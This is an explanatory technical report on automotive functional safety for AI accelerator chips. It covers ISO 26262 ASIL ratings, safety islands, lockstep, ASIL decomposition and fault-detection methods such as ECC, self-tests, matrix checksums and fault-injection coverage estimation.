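| Lock | Cores and shared logic | Two cores' worth | ASIL D |
| Hybrid | Shared logic only | Four cores' worth, minus time for tests | ASIL B |
| Split | Nothing | Four cores' worth | No protection from comparison |

The R82AE's systematic rating is ASIL D in every mode, because Arm designed it by the same process however the customer sets it up.

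### What a safety island adds

A safety island is a separately protected part of a chip that supervises the rest and can bring the system to a safe state. It usually has lockstep cores and its own memory, clock and power supply, so that it keeps running when the main processors crash. The island's software must restart a watchdog timer at regular intervals, and the timer triggers a reaction if the software hangs.

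Error-correcting memories, voltage and clock monitors, and temperature sensors report faults to the safety island or to a dedicated error-signalling block. Depending on the fault, the island may restart a processor, ignore the main processors' requests, or cut off the outputs that drive the brakes or steering.

The island needs protection from the processors it supervises. *Jacinto 7 Safety Product Overview* by Yang (2022) describes how Texas Instruments does this in its Jacinto 7 automotive SoCs. Firewalls on the internal connections block less critical parts of the chip from reaching the island's memory. "Isolation gaskets" on the connections to shared resources keep faults there from spreading to the island. For example, a gasket with a timer can end the wait if a processor outside the island never answers a request.

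### How fast the reaction must be

Detecting a fault is useful only if the car reacts in time. ISO 26262 calls the deadline the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction together must take less time than this. The FTTI depends on the vehicle and the hazard, so a chip supplier can only assume a value.

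If a false request for full braking becomes dangerous after 200 milliseconds, and the island and brake controller together need 60 milliseconds to cancel it, the fault must be detected within 140 milliseconds. A lockstep comparator in a 1 GHz processor detects a mismatch in a few nanoseconds. A software test that runs every 500 milliseconds would find a permanent fault in time in only 28% of cases, so engineers could not rely on it for this hazard.

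In *Recovery of Main Domain on Heterogeneous SOC*, Patel and Kumar describe a slower kind of supervision for Jacinto 7 chips. A core in the safety island sends a message to each of the other processors every half second and waits up to two seconds for a reply. After three failed attempts, it restarts everything outside the island. They tested this by halting a signal processor, a control core and the processor that runs Linux, and the chip recovered each time.

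Three two-second timeouts and a 1.2-second restart take 7.2 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 260 metres. Developers can shorten the timeout, but Patel and Kumar warn that a busy processor might then be mistaken for a crashed one. A reply also shows only that a processor is running, and one with a faulty multiplier would still reply. The method is useful for recovering a crashed computer, but a braking function also needs something faster.

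### Stopping safely or continuing to operate

The safe reaction to a fault depends on the driver. Arm's *Implement safety-critical isolation using safety island architecture* distinguishes fail-safe systems, which respond to a fault by limiting speed or handing control back to the driver, from fail-operational systems, which keep working despite it.

In a car with an attentive driver, emergency braking can switch itself off and show a warning. A Level 3 car can't do that, because it must keep steering and braking until the driver takes over. If the driver has ten seconds to do so, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in that time. ISO 26262 calls this period emergency operation.

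A lockstep pair that resets on every mismatch is fail-safe. Arm suggests that split-lock could instead take the faulty core offline and continue with the other at reduced capability. But the comparator doesn't identify the faulty core, so another test has to do that first, and the remaining core then runs without a checker. A safety island can also bring the car to a stop when the main processors fail. It is too small to run a large camera network, so it needs simpler information, such as radar distances or a stopping path that the main processors calculated before they failed.

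### Where Jacinto 7's AI accelerator sits

The TDA4VM, a Jacinto 7 chip for driver assistance, has a safety island that Texas Instruments calls the MCU island or MCU domain ("MCU" is short for microcontroller). Nearly everything else is in the main domain. Yang gives one systematic rating for the whole chip and separate random-fault ratings for the two domains:

| Part of the chip | Systematic faults | Random faults | Main contents |
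|---|---|---|---|
| MCU island | ASIL D | Up to ASIL D | Two small Arm cores that can run in lockstep, with their own peripherals |
| Main domain | ASIL D | Up to ASIL B | General processors, graphics, signal processors, camera hardware |

The deep-learning accelerator is in the main domain. The chip's reference manual lists the C71x signal processor there (Texas Instruments, 2019), and the company's documentation for related Jacinto 7 chips describes the accelerator, a matrix multiplier, as a functional unit inside that processor. The hardware that runs the neural network is therefore rated at most ASIL B for random faults, even though the chip as a whole can accurately be labeled ASIL D. One of the company's summary tables gives only the SoC's "up to ASIL-D" label.

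The network could not simply run on the island instead, because the island is much slower than the accelerator. Texas Instruments' *TDA4VM-Q1* product page lists up to 8 trillion operations per second for the accelerator. Yang reports about 2 billion instructions per second for the island on a standard benchmark. The units are not directly comparable, but the figures differ by a factor of thousands.

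In *Leverage Jacinto 7 Processors Functional Safety Features for Automotive Designs*, Dutt, Visalli and colleagues describe a camera system in which the accelerator, its signal processor and the general processors run the neural networks. The MCU island checks each step, makes the final decision, also using other sensors, and sends it to the rest of the car. A separate power-management chip monitors the island. If the chip detects an error, such as a bad supply voltage, it forces one of its output pins low, which puts the system in its safe state.

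The German testing company TÜV SÜD confirmed the ratings in November 2022 for revision 1.1 of the silicon. *Report on the Certificate Z10 088989 0029 Rev. 00* (Köhnen, 2022) requires the company that builds the chip into a car to follow the relevant standard when developing any safety mechanisms it adds, and to verify reaction times and test intervals itself. Texas Instruments now also lists a certificate for revision 2.0, dated August 2025.

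### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition can let a carmaker use an ASIL B accelerator for an ASIL D safety goal. ISO 26262 allows engineers to give the same safety requirement to two sufficiently independent elements, each able to meet it alone, and develop them to lower ASILs where the decomposition permits. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, written B(D) + B(D), where the letter in brackets is the original level. The standard also allows C(D) + A(D) and D(D) + QM(D). If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original.

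Suppose a Level 3 car must not brake hard when the road ahead is clear. A camera network on the accelerator requests braking, and a radar check in the safety island blocks the request if it finds no obstacle. The car brakes unnecessarily only if both fail, so engineers could develop each to ASIL B(D), which takes less work than developing them to ASIL D. Tests of the two elements working together must still meet ASIL D.

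The same arrangement makes missed obstacles more likely. The car brakes only when camera and radar agree, so a failure of either one can stop it from braking for a real obstacle. Letting either one trigger the brakes would protect against this, but then either one could also cause false braking. At Level 3, missed braking and false braking can both rate ASIL D, and neither rule protects against both. Designers need a third source of information or a more elaborate rule for combining camera and radar.

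Both cores in a lockstep pair share one design, so the pair does not qualify as decomposition for systematic faults. The supplier has to develop the core itself to ASIL D.

### What independence demands

Two elements are independent only if no single event can make both fail. ISO 26262 distinguishes common-cause failures, in which one event disables both elements, from cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other to fail. When parts with different ASILs share a chip, the standard requires "freedom from interference", the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. ASIL decomposition also requires protection against common-cause failures.

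Engineers look for both in a dependent-failure analysis. They list everything the two elements share and ask, for each item, whether one fault there could defeat both. They then add a safeguard or justify leaving the item alone. For a camera network in the main domain and a radar check in the island, the list would include:

- **Power:** the two domains have separate supply pins, including those for their clock generators, which Texas Instruments (2021) lists in the data sheet. One external power-management chip may still feed both.
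- **Heat:** both domains are on one piece of silicon, so a cooling failure affects both.
- **Connections:** the domains exchange data, so a fault can travel between them.
- **Software and tools:** both programs may use the same library or compiler, and a bug in either could affect both.

According to Köhnen, TÜV SÜD's assessment of the chip covered dependent-failure analysis. The carmaker has to analyse the sensors, power-management chip and application software because they are outside the assessed chip.

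Parts of a chip that look independent on a block diagram can still affect each other in silicon. Texas Instruments' bug notice *MCU* (2020) describes a fault in the TDA4VM's MCU island, which is supposed to keep running when the main domain restarts. If the main domain restarted while the island was waiting for an answer from it, the island's internal connections could hang and its cores could stop responding. This is a cascading failure from the ASIL B part of the chip to the ASIL D part. Texas Instruments suggested either ensuring that no requests are pending before a reset or avoiding the reset altogether, but acknowledged that neither workaround was robust against an unexpected reset.

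Texas Instruments' *R5FSS* (2020) describes another bug, this time in lockstep itself. The interrupt-handling block could fall out of step when nothing was wrong, setting off false alarms and sometimes locking up the checker core. There was no workaround, so the affected cores could run only in split mode. Later silicon revisions can remove such bugs, so a customer needs to check Texas Instruments' bug list for the revision it is buying. Both bugs are systematic faults, which the failure rates in an FMEDA would not reveal.

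### Why decomposition doesn't relax the hardware targets

Decomposition lowers the requirements for avoiding systematic faults, but the targets for random hardware faults stay at the level of the original safety goal. Two ASIL B(D) elements must therefore together meet the ASIL D values of 99% SPFM, 90% LFM and less than 10 FIT.

An ASIL B chip can still contribute, because the other element can act as a safety mechanism for it. The invented accelerator chip from the failure-rate calculation has a total of 1,000 FIT, of which its own mechanisms miss 73. If an independent radar check blocks 99% of the resulting false braking requests, 0.73 FIT remain. Leaving aside the radar hardware's own faults, the SPFM rises from 92.7% to 99.9%.

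That result assumes the radar check is independent of these faults. If 5% of the 73 FIT also disable the radar check, for example through a shared power supply, those faults contribute 3.65 FIT with no safeguard. The total becomes about 4.3 FIT, almost half the ASIL D budget for the whole braking function. If the share is 15%, the total is about 11.6 FIT, the SPFM falls to 98.8%, and the design misses both targets.

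## How are faults detected inside the AI accelerator?

Lockstep suits the small cores of a safety island, but in an AI accelerator it would mean duplicating the largest block on the chip. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda et al., 2026) describes a research accelerator whose arithmetic circuits and their buffers fill about 86% of its area. A second copy of these circuits and buffers would nearly double the accelerator's area and power without making the network run faster.

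Doran and Zapke (2021) expect that two neural-network engines won't always finish at exactly the same moment, and their preliminary measurements seemed to support this. Designers would then have to synchronise the engines before comparing them. Arteris' *Achieving ASIL Compliance in Automotive AI Systems* describes ASIL D inside the accelerator as "extremely expensive" and reports that vendors aim for ASIL A, B or C there.

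Accelerators instead combine several cheaper mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Transient faults | Permanent faults | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes and parity | Yes, in memory and on connections | Many, in the same places | Extra bits to store and move |
| Built-in self-test | No | Yes, when the test runs | The chip can't work during the test |
| Software tests with known answers | No | Some, when the test runs | Computing time |
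| Running the network twice | Yes | Only if the second run uses different circuits | Half the speed |
| Checksums on matrix multiplication | Yes | Yes | A little extra arithmetic |
| Range checks | Large errors only | Large errors only | Comparing values with limits |
| Duplicating selected logic | Yes, in that logic | Yes, in that logic | Area |

### Error-correcting codes and parity

The simplest protection for memory is parity, which adds one bit to each word to make the number of 1s even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd and the check fails. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the check passes. Because a failed check doesn't show which bit changed, parity works best for data that the chip can fetch again, such as weights with another copy in main memory.

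An error-correcting code (ECC) can also repair the word. It uses several check bits, each covering a different group of bits, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit. For a 32-bit word, r check bits must distinguish 32 + r possible single-bit flips and the case of no error, so 2^r ≥ 32 + r + 1. Six check bits are enough, since 64 is more than 39. A seventh lets the circuit distinguish single flips, which it repairs, from double flips, which it can only report.

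Safe-NEureka uses a code of this kind. The memory it shares with nearby processors stores 39 bits for every 32 bits of data, or 22% more. According to the trade website SemiWiki, Cadence's Tensilica processors also use seven check bits per 32-bit word. A 64-bit word needs only eight check bits, or 12.5% more memory, but the code can repair only one flipped bit in every 64.

If a second particle flips another bit in a word before the chip has repaired the first flip, the error-correcting code can no longer correct the word. Safe-NEureka's shared memory therefore has scrubbers, circuits that regularly read through the memory and repair single flips.

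The same codes can protect the connections between memory and accelerator. In Safe-NEureka's system, the check bits travel with the data, and the receiving end decodes them. The codes also cover addresses and write signals, because a flipped address bit would otherwise fetch the wrong word with valid check bits.

Check bits for the large external memory (DRAM) can take up space and bandwidth that the network would otherwise use. NVIDIA's *Safety Extensions for NSR*, part of a developer guide for its car computers, lists an impact on both DRAM size and bandwidth.

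ECC detects transient bit flips and many permanent defects, such as a memory cell stuck at 0. It can't detect an arithmetic error, because the encoder computes valid check bits for the wrong result. In a panel talk, Saxena (2021) gave raw rates of tens of thousands of FIT for transient faults and hundreds for permanent faults. He reported that object-detection networks without protection often gave wrong results after transient faults, and that the chip's protections eliminated these errors. Some permanent faults still got past ECC and parity, so he recommended adding tests that look for them.

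### Tests at start-up and while driving

In a built-in self-test (BIST), circuits on the chip test the rest of it. To test logic, they link the flip-flops, which are one-bit storage elements between stages of logic, into long chains. They then shift in a test pattern, let the logic run briefly and compare the result with the expected one. This overwrites the data in the flip-flops, so the accelerator can't run a network during the test.

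NVIDIA's *IST* documentation describes a self-test for its DRIVE AGX car computers. When the car starts, a separate microcontroller triggers the test, which takes over the whole SoC and checks memory and logic. NVIDIA reports more than 90% coverage, for ASIL B. For logic tests on processor cores, SemiWiki's report of a 2022 Cadence talk gives figures of about 90% coverage and 5% extra area, with a running time of milliseconds.

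Some chips test less at start-up because the driver is waiting. On one of Infineon's automotive microcontrollers, the start-up test covers only the safety-relevant flip-flops, about 8–10% of the total. A test after the driver switches off the vehicle covers all the logic.

Start-up tests find only permanent faults that already exist when the tests run. If a multiplier breaks ten minutes into a two-hour drive, the next start-up test comes too late. Saxena therefore also calls for periodic tests during the drive, often enough to meet the fault-tolerant time interval.

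Software test libraries, which check known calculations, need no extra hardware. SemiWiki notes that ISO 26262 credits them with medium diagnostic coverage.

One way to test an accelerator is to run the network on a stored image with a known result. Research from Intel and the University of Texas at Dallas, reviewed by SemiWiki, uses a subset of representative test images and looks for misclassification. A clear picture of a car may still be classified as a car when a multiplier is faulty. An image that the network only just classifies correctly is a more sensitive test, because a small error can change the answer.

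Imagination licenses designs for graphics processors (GPUs) that test themselves in idle cycles. The chip pairs up threads, which are parallel streams of work, runs test patterns on them and compares the outputs, according to Imagination's *Automotive GPU*. New Electronics' *Imagination announces automotive GPU IP with FuSa advancement* reports that, by the company's figures, the complete set of safety mechanisms takes up 10% extra area and causes almost no loss of speed.

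Imagination says the design reaches the single-point fault metric (SPFM) that ASIL B requires. Tests run in idle moments can miss transient faults, so a customer should ask how the SPFM calculation treats these faults in the arithmetic units.

### Siemens' case against lockstep and periodic tests

A Siemens white paper, announced in *Functional Safety Whitepaper* (Boorom, 2026), argues that lockstep and periodic software tests are both impractical for AI accelerators. It recommends using the accelerator's parallel structure for selective redundancy, statistical monitoring and graceful degradation (continuing with reduced performance after a fault).

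The argument against lockstep is easy to accept, since Arteris and Imagination also consider duplication too expensive. The argument against periodic tests is weaker, although they do miss transient faults and take time from the network. The earlier braking example left 140 milliseconds to detect a fault. If a test took 2 milliseconds, running it every 100 milliseconds would use 2% of the accelerator's time and find a permanent fault soon enough. A thorough test might take too long for this to work, but Boorom's announcement gives no measurements that would settle the question.

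Siemens also sells functional safety consulting and the Veloce emulator, which the white paper uses to evaluate its alternatives, so it benefits if chip makers decide that standard mechanisms aren't enough. But Boorom has served on the ISO 26262 committee since 2015, and academic groups without a product to sell have also worked on selective redundancy. The evidence supports the more modest claim that periodic tests need to be combined with a check on the real calculations.

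### Running the network twice

One way to detect faults is to run the network twice on the same image and compare the results. *FORTALESA* (2025) calls this temporal redundancy and contrasts it with spatial redundancy, in which copies of the hardware work in parallel. Imagination says that repeating the work halves the processor's performance.

The comparison catches nearly all transient faults in the arithmetic, because two separate particle strikes are very unlikely to cause the same error in both runs. It can miss a permanent fault if the same broken multiplier handles the same numbers both times and gives the same wrong result.

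The ZuSE-KI-Mobil chip avoids this problem by performing each protected calculation twice, a few clock cycles apart, on different processing elements (Kempf, Hoefer et al., 2023, *The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC*). A processing element is one cell of the accelerator's array, a grid in which neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns form pairs. The chip comes from a publicly funded German project whose partners include BMW and Infineon.

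For the second calculation, the controller swaps the inputs within each pair of rows and each pair of columns. In a two-by-two block, work from the top left cell moves to the bottom right cell. If the controller swapped only the rows, each cell's work would stay in the same column, and a permanent fault in that column's input wiring could corrupt both results.

The accelerator keeps the first result in temporary storage and writes it to memory only if the second result matches it. A mismatch triggers an interrupt, and a higher-level part of the system has to handle the fault. A safety island with two Arm cores in lockstep coordinates the chip's safety features.

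Developers can turn this protection on or off for each layer of the network, because faults in some layers rarely change the final answer. Kempf and colleagues say that the design keeps the extra hardware to a minimum, but they give no measured overhead. A protected layer repeats its loading and arithmetic, so it should take about twice as long. If protected layers account for 30% of the network's running time, the whole network would take about 30% longer. The later paper *ZuSE-KI-Mobil* (Mojumder, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip in a 22-nanometre process, still with layer-by-layer protection.

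This saving depends on knowing which layers are sensitive. If the carmaker retrains or replaces the network, it has to repeat that analysis.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) can check with much less computation than a second run. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) traces the method to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham.

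For C = AB, the column sums of C must equal the row of A's column sums multiplied by B. If e is a row of ones, multiplying a matrix by e from the left gives its column sums, and eC = e(AB) = (eA)B. The column sums of C can therefore be calculated in two ways, either directly from C or by multiplying eA by B.

Take A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]].

1. The accelerator computes C = [[19,22],[43,50]].
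2. The column sums of A are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6.
3. Multiplying them by B gives 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72.
4. The column sums of C are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72, so the check passes.

Suppose a particle flips one bit of the 43. In binary, 43 is 101011, and flipping the bit worth 16 gives 111011, which is 59. The first column sum is now 78 instead of 62, so the check fails.

A matching check on the rows can locate the error. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93. The second row of the faulty C sums to 59 + 50 = 109, which is 16 too high. The error is therefore in the first column and second row, and subtracting 16 from the 59 restores the correct value, 43.

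The column check adds little computation because its work grows more slowly with matrix size than the multiplication it protects. Multiplying two 256-by-256 matrices takes 256³ (about 16.8 million) multiplications, while the check takes 256² (about 65,500), or 0.4% as many, plus some additions. It detects both transient and permanent faults, as long as the fault doesn't distort both sides of the comparison by the same amount.

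Checksums can still add a lot of overhead because they need extra memory accesses, and large language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) proposes protecting only the layers that are sensitive to faults, which recovered most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the overhead of full protection.

Checksums miss several kinds of error:

- **Errors that cancel:** if the bit worth 16 flips in both 19 and 43, they become 3 and 59, and the column still adds up to 62. The row check would catch this case.
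- **Non-linear steps:** after a multiplication, many networks replace negative numbers with zero. The values −3 and 5 add up to 2, but after this step they add up to 5, so the sums no longer predict the result. These steps need their own protection or a specially derived checksum, such as the one that *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) develops for attention, the central operation of transformer networks.
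- **Wrong inputs:** if the accelerator reads the 5 in B as a 7, the first column of C adds up to 70, and so does the prediction. The check passes because it confirms only that the accelerator multiplied the numbers it received. If B holds the network's weights, developers can calculate its row sums in advance and store them. The row check would then catch a weight that changed later.
- **Control errors:** if the controller loads the wrong part of an image, the multiplication is correct but useless. If it skips a multiplication together with its check, there is nothing to compare.

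The checking circuit can also fail. *GCN-ABFT* (2024) describes faults in the checksum calculation that made correct results look wrong. Its fault tests left out the circuits that generate memory addresses, on the grounds that they are small and rarely hit by faults, so the tests provide little evidence about control errors.

The two sides of the check match exactly for integers unless there is a fault, but they almost never match exactly for floating-point numbers because each calculation rounds differently. Floating-point checks therefore need a tolerance, which causes false alarms if it is too tight and lets faults through if it is too loose.

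Khosla studied this for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, whose seven mantissa bits set its precision. The standard formula for the tolerance does not work for large matrices at this precision. Khosla therefore ran 20,000 fault-free matrix multiplications on a GPU, measured how far the two sides of the check differed, and extrapolated a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications.

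He then flipped bits in the results. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits, or 76%, short of the 90% target he had set beforehand. It caught none of the 600 cases with flips in the three lowest mantissa bits. Those flips changed a number by about 3% at most, which many networks would tolerate, so the missed exponent flips are more worrying.

Even one false alarm per million multiplications may be too many for a car. A network that performs 100 multiplications per image and processes 30 images a second would raise a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. The accelerator would have to repeat the calculation each time, because it could hardly hand control back to the driver that often.

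Flipping bits in a finished result is a simplified model of a hardware fault, but Khosla also cites a study of real faults, in which checksums failed to flag the errors on 14 of 15 faulty data-centre machines. Most of the errors were apparently small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. Both results concern floating-point arithmetic. Accelerators in cars often use 8-bit integers, for which the checksum comparison is exact, so these detection rates shouldn't apply to integer arithmetic, though the other four gaps would remain.

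### Checking the range of intermediate values

Developers can also run the network on many sample images, record the smallest and largest values in each layer, and treat anything outside those limits as suspect. Tedeschi and colleagues describe several versions of this method. One, called Ranger, cuts out-of-range values back to the limit so that the network can continue with a less harmful error. Another compares values in the accelerator's main buffer with the limits and reports violations.

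A range check works best on errors that make a number very large. If a layer normally produces values between 0 and 6, and the highest exponent bit of a 0.75 flips in bfloat16, the value becomes about 2.6×10³⁸ and the check catches it. If the lowest mantissa bit flips instead, 0.75 becomes about 0.754, which looks normal. The check works on both transient and permanent faults, as long as the error is large enough to push the value out of range.

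Checking values against recorded limits is weaker for 8-bit integers, because developers usually scale a layer's values to fill the whole 8-bit range, which leaves few values outside the limits to detect. It works better on the running totals inside the array, which use more bits. An unusual image can also push a fault-free layer past its recorded limits, and clipping the values to those limits would then alter a correct result.

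The harm a bit flip does depends partly on how developers trained the network. Researchers in the ZuSE-KI-Mobil project studied networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that fool a network. Under random bit flips, these networks failed almost twice as often as ordinary ones. Their 8-bit values had to represent a wider range of numbers, so each flipped bit caused a larger error. The researchers cut the failure rate of one such network by 25% by changing its training to keep the numbers small.

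### Duplicating only the sensitive parts

Designers can also duplicate only the parts of the accelerator where a fault does the most harm. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) studied the Ethos-U55, Arm's small accelerator for embedded devices, in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*. They injected more than two million simulated transient faults into its design for each of three networks.

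A block's size was a poor predictor of its sensitivity to faults. The control unit, which directs data through the array, was the most vulnerable, and a fault there can affect a large part of the computation. The unit that applies the non-linear steps is almost the same size but was much less vulnerable. A wrong value there often disappears in later calculations.

The smallest design that met Tyagi and colleagues' ASIL D target duplicated the control unit and the weight decoder, and used hardened flip-flops in several other blocks, including the multiply-accumulate array. A hardened flip-flop has extra circuitry that makes a particle strike less likely to flip it, though some types will still store a wrong value that arrives from faulty logic. Tyagi and colleagues report 38% extra area in their summary and 53% in one detailed result, compared with 100% for lockstep.

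With 15% extra area, the design's error rate fell to within about three times the target, but reaching the target took another 30%. Selective duplication also saved less area in larger designs. In the largest version, with 256 multiply-accumulate units, the best design duplicated five of the six blocks. Car accelerators have thousands of these units, so the savings may be smaller there.

The researchers gave the accelerator a share of a 10 FIT whole-chip budget in proportion to its area. They considered only transient faults, assumed that ECC or parity protected the memory, and counted a fault only if it changed the network's final answer, so their target isn't the full ASIL D requirement either.

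Designers can also triplicate a block and correct errors by majority vote. According to *ESupNNet* (2026), full triplication more than doubles the hardware, so some designs triplicate only the layers that affect the result most. Other forms of protection can add far less hardware. *RedMulE-FT* (2025) describes a matrix-multiplication engine with a fault-tolerant mode that users can switch on and off. Protecting the engine's data path made it 11 times more fault-tolerant and increased its area by 2.3%.

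### An array that splits in two

Safe-NEureka combines several of these methods. Tedeschi and colleagues designed it for satellites, where radiation is much stronger than on the ground. A satellite might need reliable results to avoid a collision but can accept an occasional error when sorting cloudy images from clear ones.

The accelerator has 16 processing elements in a four-by-four array, which splits into two halves. In performance mode, the halves process different parts of an image. In redundancy mode, both process the same part, one clock cycle apart, and the accelerator compares their results before writing them to memory. If the results differ, it returns to the start of that part and calculates it again. For a small 3×3 convolution, a common type of network layer, this takes 330 clock cycles, or 0.66 microseconds at 500 MHz.

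In both modes, the controller runs as three copies with a majority vote. In tests on the original, unprotected controller, most of the harmful faults made the accelerator skip part of its work and deliver a wrong result rather than freeze. A watchdog timer would miss many such faults, because the accelerator still finishes on time. Triplication and other changes made the controller 240% larger, but it still takes up only about 10% of the accelerator.

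With ECC on the memory connection as well, the whole design is 15% larger than the original. The other overheads depend on the mode. The first two rows below give them for a 3×3 convolution relative to the unprotected accelerator, and the last row is for a complete small image-recognition network.

| | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower | 48% lower |
| Energy efficiency | 11% lower | 53% lower |
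| Time per image | 2.89 ms | 5.22 ms |

Redundancy mode is therefore about as slow as running everything twice, but it checks the results on separate hardware, and the satellite accepts the full slowdown only for critical work. By comparison, Tedeschi and colleagues list overheads of 30.6% in area, 33% in energy and 11% in running time for Aphelios, an accelerator with a fixed set of partly duplicated circuits.

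One study injected 100,000 random transient faults into a simulated accelerator chip for each of two kinds of layer. Without protection, the accelerator wrote a wrong result to memory in 6.5–7.6% of cases. In redundancy mode, it did so in 0.20–0.25%, a reduction of about 96%. Most of the remaining errors came from faults in the voting circuits or the ECC logic.

The weights are another possible weak point, because the accelerator sends the same weights to both halves. If a fault changes a weight after the ECC check but before the paths divide, both halves use the same wrong value and their outputs match.

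Tedeschi and colleagues didn't test permanent faults. The comparison should detect a broken multiplier in one half, but the same mismatch would come back on every retry. A car version would need a limit on retries and a way to report the fault to the safety island.

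## How does a vendor show that its diagnostics catch enough faults?

Diagnostic coverage determines how much of a chip's failure rate counts against its SPFM, so a vendor has to justify every coverage figure in its FMEDA. The vendor can look up the safety mechanism in ISO 26262 and claim the coverage listed there, or it can inject faults into a model of the chip and count how many the mechanism catches.

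### Looking up a coverage class

An annex to the hardware part of ISO 26262 sorts common safety mechanisms into low, medium and high, which ISO equates with typical coverage of 60%, 90% and 99%. Some of its entries are:

| Safety mechanism | Class |
|---|---|
| Watchdog timer that reacts only to a late signal | Low |
| Watchdog timer that reacts to early and late signals | Medium |
| Software self-test of a processor | Medium |
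| Hardware redundancy, such as lockstep | High |

Vendors cite these entries. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* lists the number and class of the matching ISO technique for each mechanism. For example, periodically reading a chip's registers over a serial link counts as "online monitoring" and gets a low rating.

Beyond the lookup, ISO expects "a proper rationale" for the claimed figure, such as fault injection or an analytical argument. The classes also don't account for how often a test runs, so a test that runs too rarely to meet the fault-tolerant time interval has much lower real coverage than its class indicates.

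A block can also fail in several ways, and its coverage is the average over these failure modes, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose 70% of a block's failures corrupt data and 30% upset the order of operations. If one mechanism catches 99% of the data failures and another catches 60% of the ordering failures, the block's coverage is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 60% = 87.3%, less than the 90% that "medium" stands for.

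ISO's table for processing units has no separate row for matrix checksums or range checks, so an AI accelerator vendor that relies on them has to measure what share of faults they catch.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

Bhowmik, Babukutty and colleagues (2024), of Delft University of Technology and the chip maker NXP, describe the usual procedure in *A Unified Functional Safety EDA Framework for Accurate Diagnostic Coverage Estimation*.

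1. Engineers write the fault list. For permanent faults, each entry is a signal stuck at 0 or 1. For transient faults it is a signal and the moment at which its value flips.
2. They choose a workload, the program that the simulated chip will run. For an accelerator this could be one layer of a network and one image.
3. They run the workload without faults and record two groups of signals: the outputs that matter to the rest of the system, and the alarms from the safety mechanisms.
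4. They run it again with each fault and compare the recordings.
5. They sort the faults by whether the output changed and whether an alarm went off.

The simulation can model the chip in more or less detail. A gate-level simulation models the individual logic gates, so it is close to the silicon but slow. Designers write the chip at register-transfer level (RTL), as registers and the logic between them. Bhowmik and colleagues prefer to inject faults at this level, because designers have to go back to the RTL anyway when they find a weakness at gate level. The fastest option is to run the network as ordinary software and flip bits in its numbers, without modelling the circuit. This leaves out faults in control logic, and *ENFOR-SA* (2026) shows that software-only injection and RTL injection give different vulnerability figures for the same networks.

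A vendor with a finished chip can instead test it in a particle beam. According to *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), a beam represents real conditions better, but engineers can observe few signals inside the chip and so learn little about how faults spread.

Simulation also fits the schedule better because it can start before the chip exists. According to an account in Semiconductor Engineering, Hailo first estimated failure metrics for its Hailo-8, an AI accelerator for driver assistance, from a predecessor chip. It later ran fault injection on the new design and fixed the defects it found before freezing it. The account comes from Cadence, which sold Hailo the tools.

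### Why two tools can disagree

Bhowmik and colleagues calculate coverage as

coverage = faults with an alarm / (faults with an alarm + faults with a wrong output and no alarm).

A Cadence tool and a Synopsys tool each injected the same 422 stuck-at faults into a small memory buffer protected by error correction and duplicated control modules. The last row below shows the formula's result for their counts.

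| Outcome | Cadence | Synopsys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, alarm | 119 | 74 |
| Correct output, alarm | 77 | 94 |
| Wrong output, no alarm | 84 | 112 |
| Correct output, no alarm | 98 | 1 |
| Safe, for example because the signal is unused | 44 | 88 |
| Signal never changed during the workload | – | 53 |
| Coverage | 70% | 60% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the tools treat a fault at the input of a duplicated module. The Cadence tool also applies the fault to the wire that feeds the other copy, while the Synopsys tool confines it to one copy. Both kinds of fault can occur in a real chip.

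The formula counts alarms about faults that did no harm. If it counted only faults that produced a wrong output, the Cadence figure would fall from 70% to 59% and the Synopsys figure from 60% to 40%. Counting these alarms is defensible, because a fault that is harmless in one workload may do damage in another, but it has a large effect on the figure when most faults are harmless.

On AutoSoC, an open-source model of an automotive chip without an AI accelerator, the Cadence tool gave 98.36% and the Synopsys tool 96.12%. Combining their fault lists, 885,839 faults in all, gave 95.88%, which rose to 97.79% after the researchers reclassified some faults by hand. The ISO 26262 target for ASIL C is 97%, so the design passes on the Cadence result and the reclassified result but fails on the other two. Some reclassification is justified because the tools mislabel certain faults, but here it turned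 a fail into a pass, so an assessor would want to see the list of changes and the reason for each.

### How many faults are enough?

A large chip has too many possible faults to simulate all of them, so engineers simulate a random sample. If a mechanism's true coverage were 99%, its chance of catching 299 random faults in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. A vendor whose mechanism catches all 299 can say with 95% confidence that coverage is above 99%. For a 90% claim, catching 29 out of 29 is enough. If the mechanism misses one fault, the vendor needs a sample of 473 to support the 99% claim.

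So small a sample is risky for the vendor. A mechanism with a true coverage of 99.5% would catch all 299 faults only 22% of the time. Campaigns therefore use larger samples, often sized with a formula from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 conference paper:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p))).

Here N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, t a constant for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%) and p the expected share of faults with the outcome of interest. Setting p to 0.5 gives the largest, and so the safest, sample size n. For the 885,839 faults in the AutoSoC list and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 9,500. For a billion faults, it is only about 9,600.

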